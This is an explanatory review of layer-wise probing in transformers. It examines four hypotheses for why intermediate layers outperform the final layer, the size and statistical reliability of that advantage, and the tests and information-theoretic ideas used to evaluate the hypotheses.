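# Four hypotheses for why intermediate transformer layers outperform the final layer on probing tasks

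## Layers, probes and the four hypotheses

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a set of vectors, and it uses the last layer's vectors to predict the next word or word fragment. To find out what information the vectors carry, researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the vectors from one layer while keeping the transformer fixed. On many language tasks, probes do better on a layer somewhere in the middle than on the last layer, even though the last layer has all the computation behind it. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average advantage of between 2% and 16% on 32 text-embedding tasks.

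Nobody has settled why intermediate layers outperform the final layer on probing tasks. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists four candidate explanations: the middle layers may have richer meaning, features better suited to the task, less redundant information, or more capacity. All four are claims about vectors inside the network, so understanding them requires some idea of where those vectors come from and how a probe reads them.

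### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry, to get one vector per position. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at every position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations. The first addition comes from *attention*. For each position, the attention block computes weights over positions in the text, uses them to mix the vectors at those positions, passes the mix through a linear map and adds the result. The vector for "bank" can come to reflect a nearby "river" in this way. In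 a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In an encoder such as BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, it can also draw on later ones. The second addition comes from a *feed-forward network*, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the existing vector.

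For one position and one layer $\ell$, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a compact form:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the *hidden state* of that token after layer $\ell$. A model with 32 layers produces 33 vectors of the same length for every token, counting the embedding as layer 0. An *intermediate layer* is any layer between the embedding and the final layer.

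Because every layer only adds, the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this running sum, called the *residual stream*, as a channel through which layers pass information to one another. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, perhaps because space in the stream is scarce. So if a probe does worse on the final layer than on layer 15, later layers either cancelled the useful component or added enough other material to make it hard for a small classifier to find.

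The final hidden state $h_L$ differs from the others in what happens to it next. The model normalises it and multiplies it by an *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Training pushes these probabilities towards the actual next token, so a single linear map must be able to predict that token from $h_L$. This requirement doesn't apply directly to intermediate states, which training shapes only through their effect on the layers above.

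### How a layer-wise probe works

The experiments of Wang and colleagues are a good running example. Their task is hallucination detection, which means telling from a model's hidden states whether the answer it has just produced is false. They put questions from standard datasets to models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and labelled an answer correct if it matched the reference answer exactly. A second language model judged the answers that did not match.

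The transformer's weights stay frozen during probing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that if the weights could change, the network could rearrange its representations to suit the probing task, and the score would no longer measure what pretraining had produced. The experimenter runs each labelled text through the model once and stores the hidden states from every layer.

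A 200-token text produces 200 vectors at each layer, but a classifier of whole texts needs a single vector. The *readout* is the rule for reducing the many vectors to one. It can take the last token's vector, the mean of all the token vectors, or (in encoders) the vector of CLS, a special token at the start of the input that represents the whole text. Wang and colleagues use the last generated token because, in a left-to-right model, only that position can draw on the entire text.

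Researchers then train a separate probe for each layer. A *linear probe* multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a softmax. An *MLP probe* (multilayer perceptron) adds a hidden layer with a nonlinear function between the vector and the output. Wang and colleagues train an MLP for each layer on 9,000 answers from a question-answering dataset, use another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and score the probe on a separate test set of 7,405 to 10,000 answers. The scores plotted against layer number form the *accuracy curve*.

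Their score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than accuracy. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 80% of a model's answers are correct, a probe that labels every answer "correct" has 80% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

The *oracle layer* is the layer $\ell$ that maximises $M(\ell)$, the test score of the probe on layer $\ell$. It is called an oracle because finding it requires labels and probing every layer, which someone choosing a layer in practice would like to avoid. In the curves of Wang and colleagues, it is always an intermediate layer, though its exact position varies considerably between datasets and models.

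I would not want the reader to picture a sharp summit, though.

Wang and colleagues also ran linear probes on seven neighbouring layers of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. On AG's News, which involves sorting news articles by topic, all seven scored between 0.9828 and 0.9837, so any of them could be the oracle layer on a fresh sample. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the best of the seven scored 0.8582, the layer directly above it 0.8313, and the layer three above it 0.8566, which looks more like noise than a peak. Picking the maximum of many noisy test scores also slightly inflates the oracle layer's score.

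The height and shape of the curve depend on choices that have nothing to do with the transformer, such as the size of the probe. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) replaced a linear probe with an MLP on ELMo, an older recurrent network, and the score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29.37 to 47.45. The vectors already contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

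The readout matters at least as much, because it can change which layer performs best. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed 25 models on 13 datasets. The best layer was early in the network in 61.1% of runs that used the mean over tokens, and late in 66.8% of runs that used CLS. Most of the models were encoders, and all had fewer than 600 million parameters, so these percentages may not hold for large decoders. Even so, they show that a finding that the middle layer is best depends partly on the readout.

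For decoders, the evidence on readouts is mixed. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that the last token's state is trained only to predict what follows, not to summarise a sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token readouts can be unstable and vary between models, while the mean and maximum over tokens behave similarly. Yet in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the choice between last token and mean hardly mattered for sentiment. The mean gained 0.006 to 0.015 AUROC in three models, and no gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 readouts, including an average over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) probes points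 inside layers instead of their outputs, in which case the oracle is the best pair of layer and module.

### Where the method comes from

Layer-wise probing is about ten years old. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They found no advantage for middle layers. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they probed. But their probes predicted the same classes as the network, so training had pushed the last layer towards what the probe needed. Studies of BERT and other language models in 2019 probed for labels the models had not been trained to predict. Tenney and colleagues found grammatical and semantic information in BERT in a rough order of depth, with parts of speech first, then sentence structure,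 then semantic roles, then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Liu and colleagues ran linear probes on every layer of six models over seventeen tasks. For the transformers, the best layer varied with the task and usually lay near the middle. Later work has moved on to much larger models, but the advantage of middle layers was already visible in these, which had at most 24 layers.

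Alain and Bengio also explained why a better probe score does not simply mean that a layer contains more information. Each layer computes its output only from the layer below, so the full set of vectors at layer 20 cannot contain anything about the input that was missing at layer 10. But a small classifier may be able to extract the information more easily at one layer than at another. A single token's vector, such as the last token's, can still gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other positions. Tenney and colleagues warn that a probe's success does not show whether or how the model uses the information.

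### The four hypotheses

Wang and colleagues wanted a practical rule, a number that one could compute for each layer and use to choose a good one for hallucination detection. The hypotheses serve to motivate the candidates. In close paraphrase:

1. Intermediate layers encode rich and diverse semantic information, which helps probes.
2. Certain intermediate layers capture features relevant to the task, which make a probe easier to train.
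3. Intermediate layers compress redundant information and keep the structure that the task needs.
4. Intermediate layers have meaningful statistical structure, with a high effective capacity for information.

Each comes with one or more measures, and each measure with a rule for picking a layer.

| Hypothesis | Measure | In a phrase | Layer to pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Rich semantic information | RankMe | roughly how many directions the vectors use across a dataset | highest value |
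| (ii) Task-aligned features | Validation loss | the probe's error on held-out examples | lowest value |
| | Relative gradient norm (RGN) | the size of the probe's gradient relative to its weights | highest value |
| | Gradient signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | how consistent the probe's gradients are | highest value |
| (iii) Information compression | Curvature | how sharply the path of hidden states turns from token to token | lowest value |
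| (iv) High effective information capacity | Intrinsic dimension (ID) | how many coordinates it takes to describe the vectors locally | highest value |
| | First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID) | the first lasting peak of ID over depth | the layer at that peak |

The authors proposed FEPoID, and the other measures come from earlier work. The three measures for task-aligned features require labels because they come from training a probe, while the rest require only the hidden states.

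The hypotheses do not exclude one another. A layer could discard spelling and word order (compression) and so have room for many distinctions of meaning (richness). RankMe and ID both count dimensions, RankMe over the whole cloud of vectors and ID in small neighbourhoods, so evidence for the first hypothesis will often look like evidence for the fourth. Unlike the others, the second hypothesis, that a layer's features suit the task, comes close to restating the fact that a probe does well on it. Its measure, validation loss, is nearly the same quantity as the score it is supposed to explain.

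Each hypothesis is also only one sentence long in the paper, and words such as "rich", "redundant" and "meaningful" are defined there only by the measures in the table. Testing a hypothesis requires choosing a definition first, and that choice can decide the result. For example, Wang and colleagues take compression to mean low curvature, while Skean and colleagues also use *prompt entropy*, which is low when the token vectors of one prompt spread over few directions. If the hidden states of a prompt jump back and forth along a single line through the origin, they use only one direction, so prompt entropy is as low as possible and the layer counts as fully compressed. But the path reverses at every step, so its curvature is as high as possible, and by that measure the layer is not compressed at all.

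## Where intermediate layers beat the final layer, and by how much

All four hypotheses try to explain why intermediate layers outperform the final layer, but the size of the lead depends heavily on who measured it and how. The best layer's average lead over the final layer ranges from half a point to almost 30 points, and the best layer can be nearly anywhere in the network. Part of the lead is an artefact of picking the highest of many noisy scores.

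### Text-embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues measured the 2% to 16% figure on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. They used 32 tasks, all in English. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent. Nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, six clustering, four ranking candidate texts by relevance, and three spotting duplicates or paraphrases.

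The models were the decoders Pythia and Llama 3; BERT; LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 in which tokens can also draw on later tokens; and Mamba, a state-space model that uses a recurrent update instead of attention. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer beat the final layer, and the best layer was often around the middle of the network. The percentages are absolute, so 16% means 16 points on the benchmark's scale. Mamba also showed the advantage, so attention isn't necessary for it.

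Only the ten classification tasks train a classifier on the vectors, as a probe does. The other 22 use the vectors directly, by clustering them or by comparing the angles between them. A classifier can learn to give little weight to an unhelpful direction, but an angle comparison cannot. If all the vectors in the last layer share a large component unrelated to meaning, every pair of texts will look similar and the layer will do badly on the comparison tasks, even though a probe might still work. The benchmark average may therefore overstate how much a probe loses by using the last layer.

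Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated the 32 tasks on five decoders: Pythia with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B. The average score peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, 10% to 20% above the early and late layers. (This is not directly comparable with the 2% to 16% above, which is a lead over the last layer alone.)

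They also trained linear probes on the same models, for sentiment and four multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense. Accuracy again peaked in the middle layers, so the advantage does not depend on comparing angles. These probes were fairly rough, though, because they trained each one for a single pass over the data, with one random seed and the same learning rate at every layer. Hidden states can differ greatly in magnitude from layer to layer, so one learning rate may suit some layers better than others.

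The final layer is sometimes best. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that next-word prediction keeps improving up to the last layer, and four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested did best at the final layer.

### Where the best layer lies

Batra and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on where the best layer falls. For many combinations of model, dataset and readout, they trained both a linear and an MLP probe on every layer. After averaging each score over three random seeds, they had 617 accuracy curves. The table shows the share of curves that peak in each third of the network and the oracle layer's average lead over the final layer.

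| Task | Curves | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third | Lead of oracle layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% | 5.15 |
| Classification of sentence pairs | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% | 2.15 |
| Sentence similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% | 11.10 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 1.16 |

A point is one percentage point of accuracy, except for sentence similarity, where it is 0.01 of rank correlation. The last third includes the final layer.

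"Intermediate" describes where the curves peak better than "middle" does. Of the 617 curves, 183 peak in the first third of the layers, 140 in the middle third and 294 in the last. For single-text classification, the middle third is by far the least likely to contain the best layer.

The readout explains some of this. Overall, 61.1% of curves that used the mean peaked early and 66.8% of those that used CLS peaked late, but these figures aren't directly comparable because Batra and colleagues used the plain mean only for classification and CLS for all four kinds of task. Within classification, 88 of the 144 curves that used the mean peaked early (61%). Of the 143 that used CLS or the last token, 33 peaked early (23%) and 96 peaked late (67%). The readout therefore seems to move the peak even within one kind of task.

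Their explanation is that the mean can use evidence in individual tokens, which is already available in early layers. A word like "terrible" signals a negative review wherever it appears. The CLS vector starts the same for every text and has to gather information through attention, which takes several layers.

Changing the readout can also affect the score more than changing the layer. For the same model, dataset and probe, with each readout at its own best layer, mean pooling beat CLS on classification by an average of 8.3 points. Encoders that used CLS gained an average of only 2.38 points across three kinds of task when moved to the oracle layer.

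Across all 383 curves for encoders such as BERT, the oracle layer beat the final layer by an average of 3.00 points. The lead was 4.52 points for sentence transformers, which are trained further to produce good sentence vectors, and 12.42 points for encoder-decoders, which have one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output.

Nearly all of the 12.42 points comes from three models in Google's T5 family, which are trained to fill in missing stretches of text. On classification with the mean as readout, their best layer beat the last by 29.5 points on average and was typically only 8% of the way into the network. These three models account for 36 of the 287 classification curves but more than half of the total classification lead. Without them, the average classification lead would fall from 5.15 to about 2.4 points.

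For decoders the lead was just 1.60 points, but I would not read much into this number.

Batra and colleagues tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions, where the average lead was small. Half of the decoder curves also used a CLS readout, although these models have no CLS token. If the readout took the first token instead, it could not use any of the text after it, and every layer should do about equally badly. The curves are indeed almost flat, with the best layer leading the last by half a point and some layer in the first third always within one point of the best. In a separate check on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger decoder, the oracle layer led by 3.79 points on multiple-choice questions, though over only six curves.

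### Hallucination detection

The choice of layer can matter much more for detecting hallucinations. Wang and colleagues plotted ten curves for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five question-answering datasets. All ten peak at an intermediate layer, though not all at the same one.

Probe scores can differ widely between layers of the same model. Across the layers picked by the seven layer-selection rules, LLaMA's scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ranged from 0.557, which is close to guessing, to 0.786. Its scores on SQuAD ranged only from 0.570 to 0.638. Mistral's scores on TriviaQA ranged from 0.670 to 0.850.

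Some of the difference between the two models came from the readout. Mistral usually stops after answering, while LLaMA often continues to the 30-token limit. The extra text may repeat the answer, wander off the question or contradict the answer, and the last token then reflects that text as well. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the last token of the first sentence instead. With their own rule for picking the layer, LLaMA's average AUROC over the five datasets rose from 0.725 to 0.875, while Mistral's rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. The two models' curves also became more alike. The shape of an accuracy curve can therefore depend partly on where the answer ends.

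### The best of many layers

The oracle layer is the one with the best test score, and its lead is measured on those same scores. This favours intermediate layers simply because there are so many of them.

Suppose a network has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would classify 80% of all possible texts correctly. No layer is better than any other. With a test set of 2,000 texts, the measured accuracy of one layer has a standard error of

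$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 points. Some layers will score a little above 80% by luck, and others a little below. If the errors of different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would lie on average about 2.07 standard errors above the true accuracy, which is the expected maximum of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution. That comes to about 1.9 points. The last layer is just one of the 32, so its score averages 80%. The experimenter would report that the best layer beats the last by 1.9 points, and the whole lead would be luck.

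In practice the errors are not independent, because all the probes are tested on the same texts and most of them will get an ambiguous text wrong. Suppose that for any two layers, one probe is right and the other wrong on 8% of the texts, instead of the 32% expected with independent errors. The spread of the scores around their common average is proportional to the square root of this percentage, so the spread halves and the spurious lead falls to about 0.9 points.

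For the same reason, the position of the peak is weak evidence. On a flat curve with independent errors, every layer is equally likely to score highest, so the peak falls on an intermediate layer 31 times out of 32. All ten curves from Wang and colleagues peak at an intermediate layer, but that would happen about 73% of the time even if the layer made no difference.

The size of the differences is much better evidence. For 8,000 answers, half of them false, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.005, so chance could raise the best score among 32 layers by about 0.01. The layers in the hallucination experiments differed by 0.07 to 0.23.

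The benchmark leads that Skean and colleagues report are also fairly unlikely to be due to noise, because averaging a curve over 32 tasks before looking for its peak cancels most of it. If each task were as noisy as in the example, luck would add at most about 0.3 points to the peak, and the reported leads are 2 to 16 points.

The 3.00-point lead for encoders is more exposed to luck. Batra and colleagues found the oracle layer separately for each curve, which inflates each lead, and averaging the 383 leads doesn't remove that inflation. Most of these encoders have 12 layers. For flat curves with 80% accuracy and 2,000 test texts, luck alone would give a lead of about 1.5 points with independent errors, or 0.7 with the overlap assumed above. So perhaps a quarter of the 3.00 points could be luck at that test size, and less with larger test sets or curves that have a clear peak. The last layer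 was the best in 23.5% of these curves, so the whole lead comes from the other three-quarters.

But luck cannot explain all of the advantage. Batra and colleagues devised a rule that picks layers without labels, and the layers it picked still beat the last layer by 1.20 points on the same curves, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54. The rule does not use test scores, so it cannot favour a layer that scored well by chance.

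The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one set of labelled examples and score it on another. In the flat example, the layer that scores highest on the first set does so by chance, so it averages 80% on the second, like every other layer, and its lead disappears. Wang and colleagues' data already allow this, since the 1,000 validation answers can be used to pick the layer and the test answers to score it. Their validation-loss rule works this way.

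Choosing the layer on held-out data slightly underestimates the lead on average, because noise in the validation scores sometimes makes the experimenter pick a layer that isn't the best. The lead of the truly best layer should lie between the held-out figure and the oracle figure.

The advantage of intermediate layers is therefore common and partly real, but its size varies greatly with the task, the readout and the model. A hypothesis would have to predict a peak halfway up the network and also explain why T5 models do best near the input with a mean readout, why encoders with a CLS readout tend to peak close to the output, and why the best layer for detecting hallucinations changes when only the dataset changes.

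## How a hypothesis is tested against layer-wise probe accuracy

Researchers can test a hypothesis by computing its measure at every layer and comparing it with probe accuracy. The easiest test is correlation, where the measure should rise and fall with accuracy across layers, or move in the opposite direction if low values are better. A harder test is selection, where the layer chosen using the measure should score close to the oracle layer. The hardest is intervention, where changing only the property behind the measure, such as richness or compression, should also change accuracy.

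The table applies these tests to the measures that Wang and colleagues chose.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Against it: correlation | Against it: selection | Against it: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich semantic information | Accuracy is highest where RankMe is highest | RankMe is unrelated to accuracy, or high where accuracy is low | The layer with the highest RankMe scores far below the oracle layer | Accuracy stays the same when the vectors gain or lose directions that carry meaning |
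| Task-aligned features | Accuracy is highest where validation loss is low and RGN and SNR are high | Layers with high RGN or SNR score no better than others | The layer with the highest RGN or SNR scores far below the oracle layer | Accuracy stays the same when the task's features disappear from a layer |
| Information compression | Accuracy is highest where curvature is lowest | Curvature is unrelated to accuracy, or high where accuracy is high | The layer with the lowest curvature scores far below the oracle layer | Middle layers keep their lead when the model can no longer compress there |
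| High effective capacity | Accuracy is highest where ID peaks | ID is unrelated to accuracy, or high where accuracy is low | The layer at the highest ID, or at its first lasting peak, scores far below the oracle layer | Accuracy stays the same when ID rises or falls |

Validation loss is used only as a prediction because it is so closely related to probe accuracy that it could hardly fail the first two tests.

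### Correlation across layers

Skean and colleagues ran the first test on Pythia-410M, a 24-layer decoder. They compared measures of each layer's entropy, curvature and robustness with its scores on embedding tasks. All the measures were strongly related to the scores, and the strongest relationship was for DiME, a measure of robustness. To compute DiME, they corrupted each prompt twice with random typos and split words, then estimated how much better the two corrupted copies matched each other than randomly paired prompts did.

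The measures ranked differently for BERT. The strongest relationships were for LiDAR (another measure of robustness) and dataset entropy, which is high when the mean vectors of different prompts spread over many directions.

Skean and colleagues measured the strength of each relationship with *distance correlation*. For every pair of layers $i$ and $j$, one takes the absolute difference in the measure and the absolute difference in the score. After subtracting row and column means and adding back the overall mean, these differences form two tables, $A$ and $B$, and

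$$\text{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, it can detect nonlinear relationships, including ones that rise and then fall.

Distance correlation does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Its formula uses only the distances between the layers' values on each measure, and these stay the same if every value is multiplied by −1. A distance correlation of 0.9 between curvature and task score would therefore be equally consistent with smooth paths helping, as the compression hypothesis requires, and with sharp turns helping.

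Skean and colleagues also computed two rank correlations, which do show the direction of a relationship. They found inverse relationships for every measure except InfoNCE, a loss that is low when a layer is robust to typos. For curvature, this is the direction the compression hypothesis predicts. For DiME it is awkward, because it means the layers most robust to typos did worst on the tasks. The positive sign for InfoNCE, taken at face value, implies the same. So the measure with the strongest relationship seems to have the opposite sign from the one we would expect if robustness made a layer better at the tasks.

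In small samples, the usual estimate of distance correlation is also well above zero even when the two variables are independent. For 24 pairs of independent, normally distributed random numbers, it averages roughly 0.35.

The more serious problem is that 24 neighbouring layers are not 24 independent observations. Each layer adds a relatively small update to the hidden state it receives, so both curves tend to change gradually with depth, and two smooth curves often correlate strongly by accident. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations that $n$ such layers are worth is

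$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n \, \frac{1 - r_x r_y}{1 + r_x r_y},$$

where $r_x$ is the correlation between neighbouring layers' values of the measure and $r_y$ is the same for accuracy. If both are 0.8, the 24 layers are worth about five independent ones. An ordinary correlation must exceed 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level with 24 independent observations, but 0.88 with five.

Correlation with probe accuracy across layers is an easy test to pass, because even a measure that ignores the hidden states can score well. Suppose that accuracy in a 32-layer network climbs steadily from 60% at layer 1 to 85% at layer 16, then slips to 80% at layer 32. Layer number has a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on this curve. But choosing the layer with the highest number would select the final layer, whose weakness the hypotheses are meant to explain.

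Testing more models helps more than testing more layers, since separately trained networks are much closer to independent observations. Correlating the changes from one layer to the next, instead of the values themselves, also helps. This removes most of the drift that the two measures share across layers, though it makes noise more of a problem.

### Picking a layer

The selection test looks only at the layer $\hat{\ell}$ that the measure picks. If $\ell^*$ is the oracle layer and $M$ is the probe's test score, the *oracle gap* is

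$$M(\ell^*) - M(\hat{\ell}).$$

In the example above, layer number easily passes the correlation test but has an oracle gap of 5 points. A measure can correlate well with accuracy by separating bad layers from decent ones, a difference that may account for most of the variation in a curve that starts near chance. To select a layer well, the measure must identify the layers at the top of the curve. The selection rule must also state in advance whether to take the highest or the lowest value, which fixes the sign of the predicted relationship.

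Wang and colleagues ran this test on hallucination detection and concluded that measures known to correlate with performance do not reliably pick good layers.

A small accuracy gap is evidence for a rule only if other layers would have had a large one, since every rule does well on a flat accuracy curve. A fair test compares the rule with one that ignores the hidden states, such as always choosing the middle layer. If RankMe does no better than that, it may only be tracking depth. Even a rule that always finds the oracle layer could be measuring a side effect of whatever makes that layer good, rather than the cause.

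### Changing the property

Only an intervention can distinguish a cause of high probe accuracy from something that accompanies it. Interventional studies are much rarer than correlational ones in this literature, and each of the closest examples lacks part of a complete test.

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy in Pythia-410M while altering its inputs. As they replaced more of a prompt's tokens with repeats of its other tokens, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. When they used random tokens from the vocabulary instead, entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers. They did not report task performance, which would be hard to interpret because random repeats remove much of a text's meaning as well as lowering its entropy.

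Wang and colleagues found the reverse case. Moving the readout to the end of the first sentence greatly raised LLaMA's AUROC but hardly changed the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the selected layers. On SQuAD, the vectors of correct and false answers became better separated. LLaMA's silhouette score, which is high when vectors lie closer to their own class than to the other one, rose from 0.0006 to 0.0973. On HotpotQA it fell slightly, from −0.0001 to −0.0011. This doesn't refute the capacity hypothesis, which concerns differences between layers and not between token positions, but it does show that something other than ID strongly affects AUROC.

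Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened inside the model itself, by removing massive activations, the extremely large hidden-state values on a few tokens.

There is also an intervention that requires no access to the transformer, only some algebra. Multiply every hidden state $h$ of a layer by the same invertible matrix $A$. A linear probe with weights $W$ on the old vectors gives exactly the same outputs as one with weights $WA^{-1}$ on the new ones, because

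$$W h = (W A^{-1})(A h).$$

The best possible linear probe therefore scores the same before and after $A$ is applied. RankMe, however, can change enormously. If $A$ stretches one direction a thousandfold, RankMe falls towards 1, and if $A$ gives all directions equal variance, RankMe reaches its maximum. Curvature also changes, because stretching alters the angles between steps. Neither measure can therefore determine how well the best linear probe does. Any influence they have must come from the limits of actual probes, which are trained on a few thousand examples for a limited number of steps, often with a penalty on large weights. The true intrinsic dimension stays the same, since stretching a surface does not change how many coordinates are needed to describe it, although estimates from nearest neighbours may shift.

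### Why a peak cannot mean more information

Read literally, two of the hypotheses mean that the middle layers contain more information than the last layer. Alain and Bengio's argument, which a theorem makes precise, rules this out for a layer's full set of token vectors.

Information theory measures how much a variable $Z$ reveals about a label $Y$ by their *mutual information*,

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

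where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. The *data-processing inequality* states that no computation on $Z$ can increase this quantity. Let $X$ be the input text and $Z_\ell$ the hidden states of all its tokens at layer $\ell$. Since each layer works only from the one below,

$$I(Y;Z_{20}) \le I(Y;Z_{10}) \le I(Y;X).$$

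This holds for any label, including whether an answer is true, as long as the hidden states depend on that label only through the text. If the probe were an ideal classifier and used all the token vectors at each layer, its accuracy could never rise with depth.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that a model never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Under this assumption, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the vectors, so BERT's output carries exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. If the same is true at every layer, the ideal accuracy curve is flat.

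Most probes, however, don't take all the token vectors as input, and the inequality does not hold for a single token's vector, which can gain information through attention. For example, the full stop at the end of a film review has the same embedding in every review, so the embedding carries no information about whether the critic liked the film. After one layer of attention, the full stop's vector can carry some. Part of the rise in a last-token accuracy curve may therefore reflect a real gain in the information in that token's vector.

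This gain may end early, possibly in the first layer, because under the assumption of Pimentel and colleagues, one token's vector identifies the whole sentence once it has drawn on all of it. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and a real vector with a few thousand coordinates surely can't hold every detail of a long document in a readable form. Still, mutual information seems to explain little about why layer 15 beats layer 32 when the vectors in both layers can draw on the entire text.

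### Usable information

What differs between layers is how easily a probe can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by fixing in advance a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty about $Y$ is then the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

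$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[Z](Y)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the predictor sees $Z$ instead of no input, $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. Any realistic reader can use almost none of that information before decryption and a great deal of it afterward. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this does not contradict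 the inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

A toy network shows how this produces a peak in the middle. Suppose that layer 1 stores two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is whether they have the same sign. A linear probe can't do better than guessing, because no weighted sum of the numbers favours one label. Layer 2 adds their product to the state, which makes a linear probe perfect, and layer 3 removes it. Usable information for linear probes is therefore 0 bits at layer 1, 1 bit at layer 2 and 0 bits at layer 3. An MLP probe can compute the product itself, so its usable information is 1 bit at every layer, as is the mutual information between the state and the label.

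Interpreting probe accuracy as a measure of usable information also changes what the hypotheses can mean. "Rich" and "high-capacity" have to describe how a layer encodes information, not how much it holds. The compression hypothesis becomes easier to defend, because discarding irrelevant detail can't add information about the label but may well make that information easier to find, particularly for a probe with few training examples. The hypothesis about task-aligned features is hard to refute because it is already close to a statement about usable information.

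### Controls for the probe

If the shape of the curve depends on the probe, we need to know how much of the score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this for part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their *control task* randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and keeps it fixed, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

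On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and an MLP reached 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP, which makes the MLP's tagging score much weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points with almost no loss of tagging accuracy.

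Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second led by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read. A probe can then do well by remembering each word's usual tag, with little help from any representation of grammar. The same could happen in hallucination detection if false answers tend to mention particular names.

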